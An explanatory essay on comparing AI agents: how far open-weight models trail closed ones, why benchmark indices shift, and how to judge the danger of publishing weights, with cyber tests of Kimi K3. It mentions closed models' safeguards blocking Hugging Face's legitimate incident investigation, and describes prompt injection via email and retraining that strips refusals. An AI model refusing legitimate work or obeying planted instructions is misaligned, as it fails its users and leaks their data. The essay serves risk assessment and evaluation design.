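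One success doesn't show how often an agent will succeed. Even ten successes in ten attempts leave considerable doubt, because an agent that fails a quarter of the time has about a 6 percent chance of succeeding ten times in a row. Ten successes may be enough evidence for someone who checks every result, but not for a company that wants to let an agent issue refunds unsupervised.

A failure can be just as informative if the tester finds out why it happened. She learns from the program with the dead buttons that an agent may keep editing code without running the program and checking what the server sends. She can then tell the agent to do both and see whether that helps. GPT-5.5's failure to register for the prime-number contest likewise shows that a model may interpret permission to prepare as having no time limit. She can't conclude from either failure that the model is unable to do the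 task, or that a rival would avoid the same mistake in another test.

Informal tests are best at showing whether an agent suits a particular person. One Hacker News commenter, who was writing a compiler, found that Kimi consistently did better than Claude Sonnet and never did anything it hadn't been asked to do. Another, who needed code for 3D models, reported that Kimi made many more errors than GPT or Opus and lacked spatial understanding. Both could be right, because they were doing different work. Each can choose an agent by testing it on their own tasks, without a random sample of all programming tasks.

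Such tests also show the cost of completing a task, which can't be worked out from token prices alone. Kimi's tokens were much cheaper than Claude's, but one commenter described a complex task that both models got right, on which Kimi spent eight minutes thinking and cost about $2.25, while Claude finished in 30 seconds for about $0.20. One task can't establish which model is usually cheaper, but anyone about to switch for the lower price has good reason to measure a few more.

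## How far do open-weight agents trail closed ones?

People usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models as a lag in months. A four-month lag means the best open-weight model performs about as well as the best closed model did four months earlier. Estimates from 2026 range from about two to eight months because testers used different tasks and calculated the lag in different ways.

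### How to calculate a lag

The simplest method is a subtraction:

*lag = day the open model's weights became public − day the first public closed model scored at least as high*

Raschka measured how many days major open-weight releases since May 2024 trailed closed models at the same level on the Progress Index, a scale from Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September 2026, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, 64 days later. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

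The lag grows until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Moonshot had scheduled K3's weights for the end of July, so unless another open-weight model overtook K3, the lag had grown from 95 days to about six months by 3 November. The next day, K3.1 Pro reduced it to 64 days. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) presents those 93 days as the time Kimi took to reach the closed model's level, but Kimi took 64.

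A tiny difference in score can also change the estimated lag by months. Suppose closed models reached 320 points in June and 335 in September, and two open-weight models come out in December with 320 and 321 points. The method would put the model with 320 points six months behind and the one with 321 only three.

### Estimates from Epoch AI, AISI and Mozilla

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months from 1 January to 28 May. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model so far and looked for the most recent day on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better. It averaged the lags over all the days, so the estimate includes the way the lag grows between releases.

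Testing whether a model is "significantly better" makes the measured lag considerably shorter. Epoch AI repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark results, recalculated the scores, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. Raschka's rule also compares actual scores, so the six-month figure is more comparable to his.

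Kimi K2.6, for example, had an ECI score of 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out five months earlier. By actual scores, K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind when it was released. But the uncertainty ranges, 148 to 159 for K2.6 and 151 to 161 for Gemini, overlap so much that the more lenient rule could easily count the two as level.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 tasks that each test a specific skill, such as finding a weakness in a program. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million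 tokens per attempt. The open-weight GLM-5.2 had an average success rate close to those of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier.

The seven-month figure comes from attacks on simulated networks. In one of these, The Last Ones, the agent has to complete 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. The results don't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan.

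AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them than short tasks. It also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The claim that the lag has narrowed is based on two open-weight models from 2026 and internal tests from 2025.

In the September 2026 version of its report, which uses data up to 1 September, Mozilla estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla fitted curves to results from the research organisation METR, which measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Open-weight models became able to handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours about four months after closed models did.

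Mozilla also calculated that this task length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open-weight models would overtake closed ones within about 15 months, which is more a reason to distrust the curves than a forecast. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, but Mozilla's estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

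### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tasks alone can change a lag from two months to eight. For example, estimates differ for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights came out on 24 April 2026. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb found that V4 Pro had the smallest lag of any open-weight model on the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis calculates from several benchmarks. DeepSeek estimated a longer lag in its technical paper, which the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) quotes. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated the longest lag.

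| Tasks | Closed models at a similar level | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, version 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months | yaroslavvb |
| DeepSeek's own comparison | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 to 6 months | CFR |
| 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | AISI |
| The Last Ones | None listed; below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months | AISI |
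| CAISI's suite of benchmarks | – | About 8 months | CAISI |

DeepSeek has an interest in reporting a short lag, and an American agency that compares Chinese models with American ones might prefer a long one. But AISI's own two results for V4 Pro also differ by at least two months. The network attack required far more consecutive steps than the short tasks, so V4 Pro may be weaker at long tasks than at single skills. Its network attack result also falls outside AISI's headline range of four to seven months, a range that fits GLM-5.2 better.

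Later tests by Epoch AI showed longer lags than its general estimate of four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in October 2026, and about seven months on a September test of furniture assembly from photographs. Even a short lag can mean much worse results. The best score on the furniture test rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, so if progress was steady, a model seven months behind would score about 36 points lower.

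The choice of dates matters less, but it can shift a short lag noticeably. If K3.1 Pro's release date is taken as 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to it, its lag is 52 days instead of 64. Artificial Analysis lists 16 July as K3's release date, although only Moonshot's paid service was available then. For anyone who wants to run a model on their own machines, the release date is the day its weights are published. By that definition, GLM-5.4's lag can't be measured yet, because Z.ai hasn't published its weights.

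Closed developers also have models that the public can't use. Raschka warns that they may have reached a given score earlier with a private model, and Epoch AI notes that they sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. If Anthropic had finished Fable 5.1 two months before releasing it, K3.1 Pro would have been about four months behind what Anthropic could do. Moonshot also had its model for some time before publishing it, so comparing the two companies' abilities would require the dates they finished training, which developers rarely publish.

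All these estimates apply to users who can run the largest open-weight models or rent them from a host. In Mozilla's figures, as reported by Tom's Hardware, the best model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one graphics processor scored 23 points below. A company that can't send its data to an outside host may therefore be much more than four months behind.

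### When the index changes

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) scored Kimi K2.6 at 54 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52 on the Intelligence Index. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored both models at 44 and the newer Kimi K3 at 57. The index's tests had changed since April, with no change to the weights of K2.6 or V4 Pro.

Scores from different months aren't directly comparable if Artificial Analysis changed the tests in between. K2.6 scored 54 points in April and GLM-5.2 scored 51 in July, but on the July version K2.6 was 7 points behind GLM-5.2. The tests had changed again by October, when *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that K3.1 Pro scored 55 points, 2 fewer than K3 in July. That difference doesn't show that K3.1 Pro is worse than K3, the model it replaced. On the Progress Index, K3.1 Pro is ahead of every other open-weight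 model.

A new version can also change the gap between an open-weight model and a closed one, so even comparing scores from the same version doesn't give a stable gap. In April, K2.6 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5. In July, Artificial Analysis described K3's score of 57 as comparable to GPT-5.5's, which would put K2.6 about 13 points behind GPT-5.5.

The scores move so much because the tests change between versions of the index. Artificial Analysis used nine tests in version 4.1.1, from August, and uses nine in the current version, 5.0.1, but no test is the same in both. Four of the current tests are new editions of old ones, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0 in place of 2.1, and the other five are new to the index. Terminal-Bench now counts for 10 percent of the total. At that weight, a model that scored 78 percent on the old edition and 40 percent on the new one would get 3.8 fewer points from the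 test, even though the model had not changed.

Some of the index's points also depend on an arbitrary conversion. AA-Briefcase, the test of office work with checklists and paired comparisons, produces a rating rather than a percentage. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 becomes 50 percent and adds 7.5 of a possible 15 points to the index. A different divisor would change every model's total.

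In October, Willison found K3.1 Pro ahead of Fable 5.1 and 3 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. By early December, EconoTimes reported that K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points. In between, new closed models had come out, including Claude Fable 5.2, and Artificial Analysis had replaced the tests. The two totals don't show how much each change contributed to the wider gap. For this reason, Raschka stores the date with each set of scores in his catalogue of models and checks the index version before updating them.

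The Progress Index is meant to solve this problem. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate based on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions together with the ability of the people who answer them. In a common form,

*P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))*

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the task, and *a* is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. It works much like the Bradley-Terry model, with tasks in place of opponents. A harder test gets a higher *b*, so a low score on it needn't lower a model's *θ*. This requires some models to have taken both the old tests and the new ones. It also reduces each model to a single ability, so it can't show that an open-weight model is four months behind on short tasks and seven on long ones.

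### Do open-weight models look better on benchmarks than in use?

Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks. It thinks a plausible reason is that open-weight developers train their models specifically for well-known benchmarks, as many people suspect. If so, open-weight models trail closed ones by more than the four months Epoch AI estimates. But hosting may explain part of the difference, because a tester who won't send private tasks to the model's developer has to use another host, and some hosts run open-weight models badly.

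The blogger thezvi made the same argument about a single model in *On Kimi K3* in July 2026. He guessed that K3 was about six months behind and thought it probably did better on benchmarks than in practice. One of his reasons was that its published scores all came from running it at maximum reasoning effort, which usually took far more tokens than closed models used in similar tests. He also thought Moonshot had trained K3 partly on Claude's output. Few people had been able to try K3 by then, and he said he was less sure than usual.

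There is some evidence that open-weight agents trail closed ones by more on new tasks. Tom's Hardware cites tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in which GLM-5.2 came within a point of Claude Opus 4.7. On version 3.0, which came out a month after GLM-5.2, GLM-5.2 fell far behind GPT-5.6 Terra, which it had matched on 2.1. But the new tasks were also much harder, so the older version may have been too easy to separate the models.

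Kimi K2.6 also looked better on the combined index than on long office tasks. It was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the April index, but in July its GDPval-AA rating was 1190 to GPT-5.5's 1494, which implies that judges would prefer its work to GPT-5.5's only 15 percent of the time. The GDPval-AA tasks are public, so secrecy can't explain the weaker result. K2.6 may have been better at short questions than at long work with files.

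The evidence against the claim comes mainly from K3's result on AA-Briefcase, a fully private set of tasks that was new when K3 came out. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports a rating of 1543 for K3, second only to Claude Fable 5's 1574. With a 31-point gap, Fable 5 would win about 54 percent of comparisons between the two. Fable 5, which had come out by 9 June, was the only closed model that had scored as high as K3. K3 was therefore about seven weeks behind on this test when its weights were due, compared with 95 days on the Progress Index. If K3 owed its scores to training on public benchmarks, it should have done worse on the private test.

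K3 also came first on AutomationBench-AA, with 53 percent. In this benchmark, Artificial Analysis tests agents on 657 private tasks across several business applications.

Neither result is conclusive. AA-Briefcase has only 91 tasks from four business scenarios, so a model that suits one scenario gains on many tasks at once. The private tasks in AutomationBench-AA are a held-out part of a larger set, so a developer could still practise on similar ones. These tests rule out memorised answers, but a company's own work may differ from them as much as it differs from a public benchmark. Many open-weight models may look better on benchmarks than in use, but K3's results show that this can't be assumed for a particular model.

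K3 had weaknesses that its overall score didn't show. Its hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, was 51 percent, up from 39 percent for K2.6, although K3 also answered more questions correctly. K3 cost about half as much per task as Claude Opus 4.8 on the Intelligence Index, but more than Opus 4.8 on AA-Briefcase, where it took nearly an hour per task. Other open-weight models were still cheaper than closed ones on difficult work. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid an estimated $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6.

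Usage data are a different kind of evidence. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026, measured in tokens, were open-weight, according to a Mozilla count reported by Tom's Hardware. But closed providers took 96 percent of the revenue from models there between May and September 2025, according to the Linux Foundation. The two figures are about a year apart, and the number of tokens partly reflects low prices. They suggest that developers find open-weight models good enough for a great deal of work but still pay much more for closed models on some tasks.

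## What can a comparison say about the danger of releasing an agent's weights?

A benchmark score measures an agent as one tester ran it, with the published weights and a scaffold available at the time. That is usually enough for choosing a coding assistant. Judging whether the weights are safe to publish is harder, because other people can change nearly everything about the agent for years afterwards. They can retrain the model, remove its safeguards and put it in a better scaffold, and the developer can't recall the copies. An ordinary score may therefore understate the risk considerably.

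### How much can other people change?

Kimi K3.1 Pro is an example of how much further training can improve a model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, the stage that follows a model's general training on text and code. In July 2026, K3 scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw). Three months later, K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 percent, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Different testers produced the two scores, so differences in setup may explain part of the rise, and few attackers have Moonshot's staff, data and hardware. Even so, K3's July score did not show how much a well-equipped team could improve the model with more training.

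Removing safeguards takes far less work. Someone who downloads a model avoids the filters and monitoring of a closed service, which leaves only the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a small number of harmful training examples can undo this training, and that even innocent retraining can weaken it. Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated some of the best methods. One skilled team can also publish a version without safeguards for everyone else to use. The cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos told CBS News that safeguards on open weights are "effectively meaningless".

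Removing refusals doesn't give a model new skills, however. It raises a score only if the model was refusing some of the tasks, so a tester has little to correct for if the model already complies fully. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with and without its safeguards widens as models get larger.

The effect of better scaffolds is the hardest to predict. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, one change of scaffold doubled Claude Sonnet 4.5's score, while Liu and Han found almost no average difference between two popular scaffolds. Models released this year will run in better scaffolds next year, but attackers may also have better models by then. An old model in a new scaffold adds to the danger only if it is still some attacker's best or cheapest option.

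Releasing a model's weights is permanent. A developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can't take back weights it has already released, and a corrected version helps only if users choose to install it. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* quotes AISI as calling the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A high score on a dangerous task is therefore good evidence of danger, while a low score is much weaker evidence of safety.

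### How much risk does one more release add?

Defenders of open release reply that only marginal risk should count. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, explains marginal risk as how much a model increases risk beyond what is already available. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, another model of equal ability adds little risk.

How much danger a release adds depends on what attackers could already use. Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for hacking in June 2026, so it gave people who rely on open weights a stronger tool. Saxe (2026), who argues for wide access in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, expects attackers to avoid closed models because their developers can see what customers do with them. If he is right, GLM-5.2 is a fairer comparison than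 the best closed models, and K3's marginal risk was above zero. A comparison with the closed models, which were much better than K3, would suggest that it added nothing.

Small increases also add up. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 percent, K3 32.2, GLM-5.3 54.4 and K3.1 Pro 74.7. No model scored more than 23 points above the one listed before it, but the total rise was 50 points, and all four sets of weights came out between June and November 2026. The exact increases are uncertain because the two higher scores come from Moonshot's table and the two lower ones from government testers. Tse and colleagues warn that each release can look acceptable while the total risk grows substantially, and they want developers to review the trend as well as the latest model.

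A second reply is that the most capable open-weight models are too large for most attackers to run. According to ITHome, K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Even the 4-bit version would need 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and that would leave almost no room for the agent's history. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from retraining and running the largest models comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

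The hardware requirement rules out most amateurs but not the organised groups that could do the most damage, and an attacker can rent hardware. Smaller models may also soon be good enough. ITHome lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 85.7 percent on Moonshot's own test of exploit writing, and K3.1 Pro at 81.0 percent. If V4.1 Flash is about as large as V4 Flash, which has 304 billion parameters, it needs roughly a ninth of the memory that K3.1 Pro does.

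The third reply is that defenders gain as well. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into servers at Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models through its website. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face investigated, the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified some of the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. Saxe adds that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before releasing it. He thinks skilled attackers could already get into almost any organisation, so AI helps them less.

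Zhang is more doubtful, because an attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to guard against all of them and can't yet trust AI tools with the most important systems. He cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term. Lambert (2026) reconsidered his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after a run of critical security flaws came to light in October. He describes this as when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, but he also thinks the rush to repair the flaws looks like the system working.

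These events don't settle whether attackers or defenders gain more from open weights in particular, because closed models can find flaws too. Tse and colleagues say the answer depends on whether defenders adapt faster than open-weight models improve and reach attackers. A benchmark of attacks can't measure that, so its results would have to be considered alongside evidence such as how long organisations take to install security patches.

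The lead of closed models also protects against some threats. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that if the leading closed models were reliably on humanity's side, a weaker open-weight model would have little chance of seizing control from them. But a criminal with an open-weight agent doesn't have to defeat the best defenses and needs only to find one badly maintained network.

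### The UK-US assessment of Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* came out on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing K3's weights. The institutes used two tests.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks based on real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The agent starts with information about the flaw and has to build a working exploit. It gets credit for partial progress, so a score of 32 percent doesn't mean it completed 32 percent of the tasks. The other test was The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack that AISI also used to estimate how far open-weight models lag. K3 had ten attempts, with the same token limit as in AISI's tests.

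The table combines the institutes' results with the more precise ExploitBench scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks with full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
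| Complete attacks in The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | – | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the two strongest |

The institutes switched off the system-level safeguards of the closed American models so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting either kind of attack. The table therefore compares the models' capabilities. A member of the public who asks a closed model for the same help faces its safeguards, so the gap in what an attacker can obtain is smaller than the gap in scores, and K3 may even have been more useful to an attacker than a closed model.

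The most eye-catching comparison, one complete attack against six or seven, rests on very few attempts. Suppose K3 and a rival are equally good, and that 7 of their 20 attempts succeed. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance would divide the successes at least as unevenly as 1 and 6:

*p = 2 × [C(10, 0) × C(10, 7) + C(10, 1) × C(10, 6)] / C(20, 7) = 4,440 / 77,520 ≈ 0.057*

This is just short of significance at the usual 5 percent level. For 1 success against 7, the same calculation gives about 0.020. That slightly overstates the evidence, because the rival is the best of several closed models, and the best of several results is usually partly due to luck. The institutes also took the figures of six and seven successes from earlier tests. In other AISI tests on the same network, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Against that result, *p* is 0.58, so K3's single success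 can't distinguish the two models.

One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3 to 45 percent. If the rate is 10 percent, a repeat of the test would produce no successes about a third of the time, and reporters might then have written that K3 couldn't complete the attack. At the same rate, an attacker who could make 20 independent attempts would have an 88 percent chance of at least one success.

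The other measures are more reliable. Bad luck can't plausibly explain a score of 0 of 41 against an average of 20 of 41, although a model with a 7 percent chance of solving each task would still score zero about one time in twenty. The average step reached also draws on all ten attempts, including the failures. K3 was clearly behind the leading closed models at writing exploits and very probably behind them at attacking networks.

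The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built route to the goal. In a real network, a failed attempt may alert somebody, so 20 attempts wouldn't be independent. The institutes could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their estimate of K3's overall ability came from ExploitBench alone. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that a copy of K3 that the evaluators ran themselves performed strongly on short, well-defined security tasks.

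K3 did better on general benchmarks than these results would suggest. The Decoder suggests that the explanation may be distillation, or training one model on another's answers. A US official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable, and that output would contain little about attacks because Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, since a developer that gave little attention to security tasks would produce the same pattern. Whatever the cause, the weakness didn't last. K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 percent in October, close to the 76.2 percent that the leading American models had averaged in July. By October, the newest closed models had moved further ahead, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 91 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 100 percent.

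### Testing the worst case before release

A developer can find out what retraining might add to a model by doing it before releasing the weights. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models in 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, OpenAI collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, it trained the model as an agent on capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI then compared the retrained models with other open-weight and closed models.

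The retrained gpt-oss still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that OpenAI had already placed below the High level of biological risk in its safety policy. If OpenAI couldn't make gpt-oss as dangerous as o3, the reasoning goes, attackers with less skill and money probably can't either.

This is much better evidence than an ordinary score, but it depends on how hard the developer tried. An attacker may have data that the developer didn't think of, and will have years to find better methods. The margin can also be small. Zhang notes that on one test of practical biological knowledge, gpt-oss-120b was only 1.2 percentage points behind o3, and that other leading open-weight models did about as well. By the marginal-risk argument, the other models' scores are reassuring because the same knowledge was already public. But the best models on this test came within five points of OpenAI's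 estimate for human experts, which is less reassuring.

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The gpt-oss study supports only the narrower conclusion that one capable team with a particular method and budget didn't get past a stated level, so anyone relying on the study needs to know the budget.

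The framework by Tse and colleagues, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, would make such tests a regular part of every major open release. Ordinary testing, with prompts and replies, gives only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave. Under the framework, developers should therefore give auditors full access to the weights and test the effects of retraining, direct editing of the weights and the other changes that users could make. They should repeat the affected tests if the training data, tools or release method changes significantly.

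Under the framework, an ability that would be acceptable in a closed model may be too dangerous in an open-weight one, because more people can use the open-weight model and the developer can't supervise them. Developers should therefore set a lower threshold for open weights. They should also consider how well society could withstand the harm. For example, the same model might be acceptable only after hospitals and banks have repaired their systems.

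The result places a model in a green, yellow or red zone. Green models can be published straight away, yellow ones need restrictions or a staged release, and red ones should not be published. The framework gives GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Selected security partners tested it first, paying customers got access next, and Z.ai published the weights last. Z.ai helped to write the framework, so its own release isn't a neutral example. The framework also relies on an overall judgement of risk, with no separate threshold for each factor, which leaves a lot of discretion to a developer who wants to release quickly.

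Zhang would reduce that room by requiring testers to describe the attacker before they begin. His taxonomy covers the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Suppose a model helps its user complete 8 of 10 steps towards some harmful goal. The model would only speed up a government laboratory that could already do all ten. A lone amateur might never complete the last two steps, but a small group with one trained member could. Testers who choose the attacker after seeing the score can therefore make the same score look harmless or alarming.

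### Removing attack skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of how Moonshot tried to limit the model's hacking ability during training. As post-training continued, the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the later reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish, and kept ordinary programming tasks.

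It then tested two versions on an internal set of tasks about recently disclosed flaws in real software. The version trained without the removal solved 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, and the published version solved 81.0 percent. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* gives the same figures and adds that the published version was still better at this than K3.

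Few developers publish this kind of comparison, but the effect found here is modest and may not be real. The two percentages are exactly what 19 and 17 successes out of 21 would give, and the scores for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (85.7) and GLM-5.3 (57.1) on the same test correspond to 18 and 12 out of 21. If the test does have 21 tasks, the model completed two fewer without the data. Fisher's test gives a *p* of 0.66 for that difference, so two training runs with identical data could easily have differed as much. A set of 42 or 63 tasks could produce the same percentages and would provide somewhat stronger evidence.

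Filtering can work better than this. Tse and colleagues call it one of the most durable defences, because retraining can't restore an ability that a model never learned. In the studies they cite, models that had never seen the hazardous material resisted harmful retraining far better than models that developers had corrected afterwards, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But in those studies, developers filtered the data for the first stage of training. Moonshot started from K3 and filtered only the data for later training, so K3.1 Pro inherited whatever K3 had already learned. Skill at finding flaws also overlaps heavily with skill at programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. And filtering doesn't stop an agent from using dangerous information that someone gives it or it finds online.

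The danger of the release depends less on the 9.5-point drop than on how much work it would take to reverse that drop. A worst-case test would be to retrain the published model on security tasks and measure how long it takes to regain the lost points. If it took an afternoon, the removal would protect only against people who don't retrain models.

Moonshot defends the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with closed models. According to The Indian Express, the company doesn't want its open weights to push forward "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company also said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Maier objects that outsiders can't check this claim because it rests on an internal test. On the public ExploitBench, K3.1 Pro finished slightly below July's leading American models, which fits the claim. But the institutes had tested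 those models with their safeguards off. K3.1 Pro could therefore be behind the absolute frontier and still add marginal risk by extending what an attacker can actually get.

### What an agent can do and what it agrees to do

An agent's risk depends on its conduct as well as its ability, in particular whether it agrees to harmful requests and whether strangers can turn it against its own user. The UK-US assessment measured K3's ability in detail, but on conduct it reported only that the safeguards didn't prevent K3 from attempting the attacks. It doesn't give a refusal rate to compare with another model's.

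A useful comparison of refusals needs both the share of harmful requests that an agent carries out and the share of legitimate requests that it refuses. An agent that refuses every request carries out no harmful ones, but it is useless. Hugging Face's experience with Claude shows that refusals of legitimate requests can matter in an emergency.

An open-weight model's refusal rate applies only to people who use the model unmodified. It gives some indication of the risk from an ordinary user who makes a reckless request, but almost none of the risk from a determined attacker, who can remove the refusals or download a version with them already removed. A closed model's refusal rate applies to all its customers except those who get around the safeguards. An open-weight model and a closed model that both refuse 95 percent of harmful requests can therefore present very different risks.

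In other cases, the attacker isn't the user. Suppose a company's agent reads incoming email, and a stranger sends a message telling it to forward the customer list to an outside address. The agent receives both the email and its user's instructions as text, and may obey the email. This attack is called prompt injection. The company has no reason to remove its agent's safeguards, so the published model's behavior is directly relevant, as long as the company's own retraining hasn't weakened them.

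Open weights help both the stranger and the company. The stranger can download the same model and try thousands of messages in private until one works, whereas repeated attempts on a closed service might attract attention. The company can retrain its copy to resist such messages and inspect the model's internal workings, which a customer of a closed model usually can't do.

Testers have to measure an agent's ability separately from its conduct. An agent that never opens the email will never obey the instruction in it, so it would look perfectly secure, just as an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of tau-bench's airline tasks. A fair test counts only the runs in which the agent read the planted text. It records whether the agent tried to obey and, separately, whether it succeeded, because an agent that tries and fails today may succeed after an upgrade. It also reports how many of the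 user's own tasks the agent completed.

Small samples are especially misleading in these tests. An agent that obeys 1 percent of planted instructions has a 61 percent chance of obeying none in 50 runs. If it then reads 1,000 messages with planted instructions, it will obey about ten of them, and obeying one may be enough to leak the customer list.

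## On what evidence should developers and governments decide on open release?

American officials were discussing sanctions over Kimi K3 before any government had published a test of it. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that Moonshot began selling access to the model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. During those eleven days, outsiders were debating the release of weights they could not yet download, and they could use K3 only through Moonshot's service.

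### What people knew about Kimi K3 in July

The early excitement about K3 came largely from votes in Arena's blind comparisons. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that visitors see). K3 also tied GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's general text ranking. Axios warned that the model had been out for only hours and that early results might overstate its reliability. The votes were good evidence that people liked the web pages K3 made, but almost no evidence of whether a criminal could use it to break into a hospital's network.

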